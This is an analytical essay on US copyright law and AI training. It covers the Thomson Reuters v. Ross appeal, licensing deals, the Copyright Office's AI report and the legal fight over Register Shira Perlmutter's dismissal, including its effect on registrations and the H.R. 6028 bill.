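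The Copyright Alliance had filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters. According to its *Amicus Briefs in ‘Thomson Reuters v. Ross’ Case*, the brief dealt largely with whether copyright protects the headnotes at all. The court held that it does. The Authors Alliance, a separate group, had told the Office that AI training was unlikely to do significant market harm. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), it objected that the judges had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

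Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should worry generative AI developers facing lawsuits. They have some reason to worry, because the ruling shows that training an AI system does not by itself excuse copying. Sterne Kessler, an intellectual property law firm, notes in *First Federal Ruling Rejects Fair Use Defense for AI Training Data* that a California court had already applied the trial court's decision to an AI tool that generates study materials.

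But the ruling gives dilution little support. Ross's system only retrieved passages from existing court decisions and created no new text. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, added that the headnotes were not very creative and that Ross competed more directly with the owner than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. Copying a rival's product to take its customers is a familiar kind of harm, which the court could recognize without a new theory.

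The case may matter more for lost licensing. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, held in February 2025 that an effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported. His ruling can be reconciled with those of Alsup and Chhabria four months later, which seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Bibas thought Ross's use was not transformative, while the other two thought that training a language model was. If lost fees count only when a use is not transformative, they mostly reinforce the decision on the first factor and seldom change the result. The Alliance wants courts to give lost fees independent weight.

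In April 2026 the Third Circuit held that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, had probably made fair use of technical standards that it republished word for word. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes that result to the copyright owner's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken over its market.

No federal appeals court appears to have ruled on generative AI training, and Law360's *IP Notebook* still describes the theory of competition from AI-generated works as "unsettled". The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked him in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and he accepted 56 amicus briefs on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). His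 court must follow *Texaco*, so the Alliance's licensing argument has a better chance there than it had in San Francisco.

### Is voluntary licensing working?

The Office wanted the government to leave the licensing market alone. That market includes direct deals between an owner and a developer, and collective licensing, in which one body licenses the works of many owners and so replaces thousands or millions of negotiations. According to Public Knowledge's summary, the report said Congress should consider extended collective licensing if markets fail to develop or become anticompetitive. Under that system, the law lets a body that represents many owners in a field license the works of owners who never joined it, though those owners can usually opt out.

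The Alliance welcomed the Office's advice to leave the licensing market alone because voluntary deals let both sides choose their terms. An owner can hold out for a better price or refuse altogether, whereas extended licensing, the Office's fallback, would make a work available unless its owner objected. The Alliance's response did not mention this fallback. Public Knowledge agreed that Congress should wait to see whether markets develop.

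The Copyright Alliance titled this part of its response with the claim that voluntary licensing "Is Working". It quoted the Office's statement that such licensing "may be workable, at least in certain contexts", such as popular music and stock photography. The Alliance's example of successful collective licensing was the Copyright Clearance Center. But the AI licence the Center launched in 2024 was aimed at companies' internal use, which is very different from training a general-purpose model on millions of books.

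There is now much more evidence of licensing than in May 2025. The Copyright Alliance cited deals to Judge Stein, including those of *The New York Times* with Amazon, Universal and Warner with Stability AI, the major record labels with the music company Klay, and Princeton University Press with Cashmere in August 2026. Lawsuits have also led to licences. Universal settled with the song generator Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license its music for a new service. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, reached after *Bartz*, is weaker evidence because it pays about $3,000 a book for past piracy and gives Anthropic no right to train on those books in future.

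These deals support the claim that licensing works for large companies with valuable catalogues, as the Office expected. They provide much less evidence about the two million individual creators whom the Alliance represents. The academic publisher Wiley, which expected to earn $44 million from AI deals in 2024, confirmed that its authors could not opt out. For blog posts, reviews and family photographs, the Office thought that the cost of finding and paying the owners might exceed what the works are worth as training data. Even among large companies the market is incomplete. *The New York Times* licenses its journalism to Amazon and is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using it without a licence.

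## The dismissal of Shira Perlmutter and the lawsuit

Shira Perlmutter sued the White House to keep her job as Register of Copyrights a week before the Copyright Alliance published its response to the report. Her case matters to the Alliance's members because the owner of an American work normally must register it with the Copyright Office before suing anyone for copying it. The Alliance nevertheless appears to have issued no formal statement on her dismissal.

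### What the Alliance said

In its roundup of news for May 2025, the Copyright Alliance reported Perlmutter's dismissal and summarized the legal claims in her lawsuit and her first defeat in court, but gave no opinion on who was right. As of June 2026, its list of amicus briefs included none in her case. The group says it decides whether to file a brief by considering how a ruling could affect copyright law and creators more broadly.

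Keith Kupferschmid, the Copyright Alliance's chief executive, praised Perlmutter before and after her dismissal, but he did not say in these statements whether the president could lawfully dismiss her. In written testimony to a House committee, *Statement of Keith Kupferschmid* (2024), he commended her "expert leadership" and the Office's unusually quick handling of applications. After the dismissal, he told NPR that Perlmutter was "beloved" for her hard work, even by people who disagreed with her (Limbong, 2025). In a 2025 Thanksgiving post published by the Copyright Alliance, he named her as one of three "stellar" Registers he had worked with and included "the ouster of two Registers" among the hardships that the Office's staff had endured. The other ousted Register was presumably Maria Pallante, whom Carla Hayden, then the Librarian of Congress, removed in 2016.

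Other groups took a position on the dismissal within days. The Authors Guild (2025) called it "unprecedented and unlawful" and described it as a transparent attempt by the White House to interfere with a nonpartisan agency that advises Congress. More than 7,000 individuals and organizations signed a petition for Perlmutter's reinstatement, which the Authors Guild delivered to members of Congress the following weekend. A list of statements compiled by infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians, shows that Public Knowledge also condemned the dismissal, although it thought poorly of the report's reasoning.

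### Did the report cause the dismissal?

Joe Morelle, the top Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library of Congress, said it was "surely no coincidence" that Trump fired Perlmutter less than a day after she "refused to rubber-stamp Elon Musk's efforts" to train AI models on copyrighted works (Committee on House Administration Democrats, *Morelle’s Statement on Abrupt Firing of Shira Perlmutter, Register of Copyrights*, 2025).

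People close to the Office gave *Publishers Weekly* a different account, which NISO (2025), a standards body for libraries and publishers, reproduced in part. They thought it more likely that Perlmutter had heard she was about to lose her job and ordered the report's release to get it into the public record. Moss also thinks the Office hurried.

The second account is more convincing. Its sources, though anonymous, may have known what happened, whereas Morelle was inferring a motive from the dates. The White House had also dismissed Hayden the day before the report came out, so it was already replacing the Library's leadership. That doesn't rule out Morelle's explanation, since officials could have known what the report would say before its release. But Perlmutter's main legal claim, that the president had no authority to dismiss her, doesn't depend on his reason for doing so.

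### Who may dismiss the Register

The president appoints the Librarian of Congress with the Senate's approval, and the Librarian appoints and directs the Register. In the Copyright Alliance's *Why Courts Should Dismiss Challenges to Copyright Registrations Issued in the Interregnum*, Jon Baumgarten, the Office's general counsel in the 1970s, recounts the administration's two attempts to remove Perlmutter as Register. The president first dismissed her himself. Todd Blanche, a Justice Department official whom the president had named acting Librarian, then "ratified" the dismissal and designated Paul Perkins as acting Register. Robert Newlen, who had become acting Librarian under the Library's own regulations, refused to recognize Blanche.

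Perlmutter argues that both attempts to dismiss her failed. She says only a Senate-confirmed Librarian can dismiss the Register, so the president could not do it directly. She argues that Blanche could not do it either, because he was never lawfully acting Librarian. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets a president temporarily fill some senior posts without Senate confirmation, but it covers executive agencies, and she says the Library belongs to the legislative branch.

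The administration relies on the Vacancies Act and on the president's constitutional control over people who exercise executive power. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denied Rehearing in Copyright Chief Reinstatement Case* (2025), the administration argued that the Register "plainly exercises executive powers" by ruling on copyright applications, issuing regulations and overseeing royalties.

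That description of the Register's work is fair, but it isn't enough to win the administration's case. The Office advises Congress and also makes decisions that bind the public. Even if the Constitution entitles the president to control those decisions, he might have to do so through a Senate-confirmed Librarian. And an office can exercise executive power without being part of an "executive agency" within the meaning of the Vacancies Act. Perlmutter accepts that a properly confirmed Librarian could dismiss her.

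### The rulings so far

The trial judge, Timothy Kelly, called the Library a "unicorn" because it mixes legislative and executive functions, and he asked why Congress had not joined the case. He refused to reinstate Perlmutter on 28 May and again on 30 July 2025 because she had not shown irreparable harm, which is harm that a later victory could not put right. At the May hearing he said any such harm would fall on the Office, not on her. Because he ruled on this ground, he did not need to decide what kind of institution the Library was.

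She appealed the next day. According to Law360's *Shira Perlmutter v. Todd Blanche, et al*, she asked the D.C. Circuit appeals court to return her to her job before Congress came back from its recess on 2 September. The court ruled for her on 10 September, by two votes to one. Judges Florence Pan and J. Michelle Childs barred Blanche, Perkins and the White House from interfering with her work during the appeal, and Judge Justin Walker dissented (Publishers Weekly, 2025). The majority reasoned that Perlmutter was still serving as Register, so removing her would disrupt the Office but an order in her favour would not. Kelly had set aside harm to the Office because it was not harm to Perlmutter herself, but the majority treated it as a reason to leave her in place. Law360's *PERLMUTTER v. BLANCHE et al* records that her lawyers also read the ruling as saying that Trump had probably never had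 the power to dismiss her.

The full appeals court declined to reconsider the order on 1 October, and the administration went to the Supreme Court. The justices put off a decision until they had ruled in two larger disputes over the president's power to dismiss officials: *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and *Trump v. Cook*, about Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. On 30 June 2026, after deciding both cases, they refused to suspend the order protecting Perlmutter (Mount, 2026, *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*). She stays in office while the case continues, but the refusal does not settle whether her dismissal was lawful.

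The day after the Supreme Court's refusal, the trial court told both sides to explain by 14 August how *Slaughter* affected the case, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026). The Alliance again reported the news without comment. In autumn 2026 the administration was still asking the D.C. Circuit to let it remove Perlmutter. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* summarizes the administration's argument that the decision protecting Cook for now does not entitle Perlmutter to the same treatment.

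The administration has a point about Cook, because Congress allows a president to remove a Federal Reserve governor only for cause and has given the Register no such protection. But Perlmutter can still win if the court rejects that comparison, because her case rests on who dismissed her, not on the grounds for her dismissal. *Slaughter* could matter more, since it bears on the administration's claim that the president must control anyone who exercises executive power.

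As of early December 2026, no court appears to have issued a final ruling, and Perlmutter continues to do the job. In May 2026 she was the only witness at a Senate hearing on the Office's work, where senators asked her about topics including fair use and AI training.

### Registrations issued during the dispute

The Office received 481,038 registration applications in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Kupferschmid's 2024 testimony. At that rate, about 160,000 would have arrived between Perlmutter's dismissal in May 2025 and the appeals court's order in September. The Office stopped issuing registrations on 12 May 2025. It resumed twelve business days later, using its official seal but omitting the Register's customary signature.

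Baumgarten's post, which the Alliance published on 21 July 2025, discusses the legal effect of those certificates. The Copyright Act assigns registration to "the Register" and bars most lawsuits over American works until the claim is registered. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that the Office must have issued the registration and that applying is not enough. If a songwriter received a certificate in June 2025 and then sued a company for copying her song, the company could therefore argue that no lawful Register had approved the certificate and ask the judge to dismiss her case.

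Baumgarten thinks the missing signature matters little, because the Act requires only the seal. But somebody with authority has to apply the seal, so the objection remains. He also points out that an owner with a defective registration can normally apply again or ask for expedited processing, but neither would have helped here, because every new certificate issued during the dispute would have had the same defect.

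His solution comes from *Reed Elsevier v. Muchnick*, a 2010 case in which he represented the plaintiffs. Lower courts had treated registration as a limit on their jurisdiction, which judges cannot waive even when the result is unfair. The Supreme Court held that it was instead a rule about how to bring a claim. Baumgarten argues that judges may excuse noncompliance with such a rule when fairness demands it. In *VHT v. Zillow*, the federal appeals court for the western states did so for a company that had sued with only a pending application, before *Fourth Estate* ended that practice. He adds that the disputed registrations served the rule's purposes because examiners had checked the claims, the public had a record of them, and the Library had access to copies of the works.

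The weak point is the inference that the requirement can be excused because it is not jurisdictional. In *Reed Elsevier*, the government argued that the requirement should still ordinarily be mandatory, so a judge would have to enforce it if a defendant objected in time. The Supreme Court left that question open, as Baumgarten acknowledges. If a court adopted the government's view, the songwriter would have to show that her case was an exception. She would have a good argument, since she did everything the law required and the defect arose from a dispute between other people.

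Besides letting owners sue, registration gives them access to statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. Baumgarten concedes that his argument does not settle whether owners with a disputed registration qualify for these damages, or whether the certificate still counts as evidence that the copyright is valid. He calls a final answer on the registrations' status "the best solution for all concerned". He does not say who he thinks the lawful Register was.

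The September 2025 order only partly solved the problem for new registrations. If the administration eventually wins, defendants could make the reverse argument and challenge certificates the Office issued under Perlmutter.

### H.R. 6028

Congress could settle the question for future Registers by changing the law. H.R. 6028, sponsored by the Virginia Republican Morgan Griffith, would have the president choose the Register, subject to Senate confirmation. A bipartisan commission of members of Congress would choose the Librarian instead of the president, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Panel OKs Bill to Let President Pick Copyright Chief* (2026). The House committee approved the bill 11–0 on 14 May 2026, and the House passed it by voice vote on 8 June. The Senate appears not to have voted on it.

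Accounts differ on which branch the Office would belong to under the bill. Bloomberg Law's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026) describes a move out of the legislative branch. According to the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *House Passes Legislative Branch Improvements Legislation* (2026), Morelle, who had called Perlmutter's dismissal a "power grab" but supported the bill, told the House that the amended text keeps the Office in that branch. The choice of branch may matter less than whether the president can fire the Register. Bloomberg Law reports that the bill would bring him closer to having that power, which Perlmutter says he lacks now.

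EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the bill would end the Library's supervision of the Office and make the Office much more political. The Librarian now has the final word on exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks. IPWatchdog's *Bill Aimed at Fixing Problems Raised by Perlmutter Suit* (2025) reports that the Library Copyright Alliance, a coalition of library associations unconnected to the Copyright Alliance, worries that under the bill nobody would check the Register in that process. Perlmutter told senators in May 2026 that the Library was a natural home for the Office, according to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026).

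The Copyright Alliance seems to have taken no public position on H.R. 6028. Its roundups for May and June 2026 only describe the bill and the votes. It was more outspoken about an earlier bill to make the Register a presidential appointee. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-613*, the House passed that bill by 378 votes to 48 in 2017. Kupferschmid told the Senate in 2018 that the change would give the Office "a greater say in how it operates". In 2024 he was still complaining that the Library's technology department had been slow to prioritize the Office's outdated registration system.

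Those arguments would also support H.R. 6028, but they date from before a president had tried to dismiss a Register, and they concern computer systems and management. AI makes it more important who chooses the Register. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House committee that the administration had not decided whether AI developers should compensate copyright owners. He said it did believe that developers should be allowed to train on publicly available material, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026). A president who holds that view could nominate a Register who shares it, and the next report on AI training might be very different.

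### The report's legal standing

The Copyright Office appears not to have published the final version of the report by early December 2026. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggested that the Supreme Court's refusal to let the administration remove Perlmutter could lead the Office to publish it. The firm thought formal publication could help people suing AI developers.

The Copyright Alliance had argued that the report's pre-publication status "should have no impact on how Congress or the courts consider the report", because the substance would stay the same. This is mostly right as a matter of law, because a judge will follow the Office only as far as its reasoning is persuasive, and adding an executive summary will not improve that reasoning. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both departed from the Office's view of lost licensing fees. Agreement between a judge and the Office does not by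 itself show that the judge relied on the report.

The Alliance was too confident that the substance would not change. It made the argument on 29 May 2025, the day after Kelly first refused to restore Perlmutter, when the administration was insisting that Perkins ran the Office. A new Register could have rewritten or withdrawn the report, and still could if Perlmutter loses. The delay has also created a problem that the Alliance could not have foreseen, because the report predates the rulings in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and the *Ross* appeal, as well as many of the licensing deals that the Alliance now cites in court. To finalize the report, the Office will have to either leave out the main court decisions on AI training or break its promise not to change the substance.
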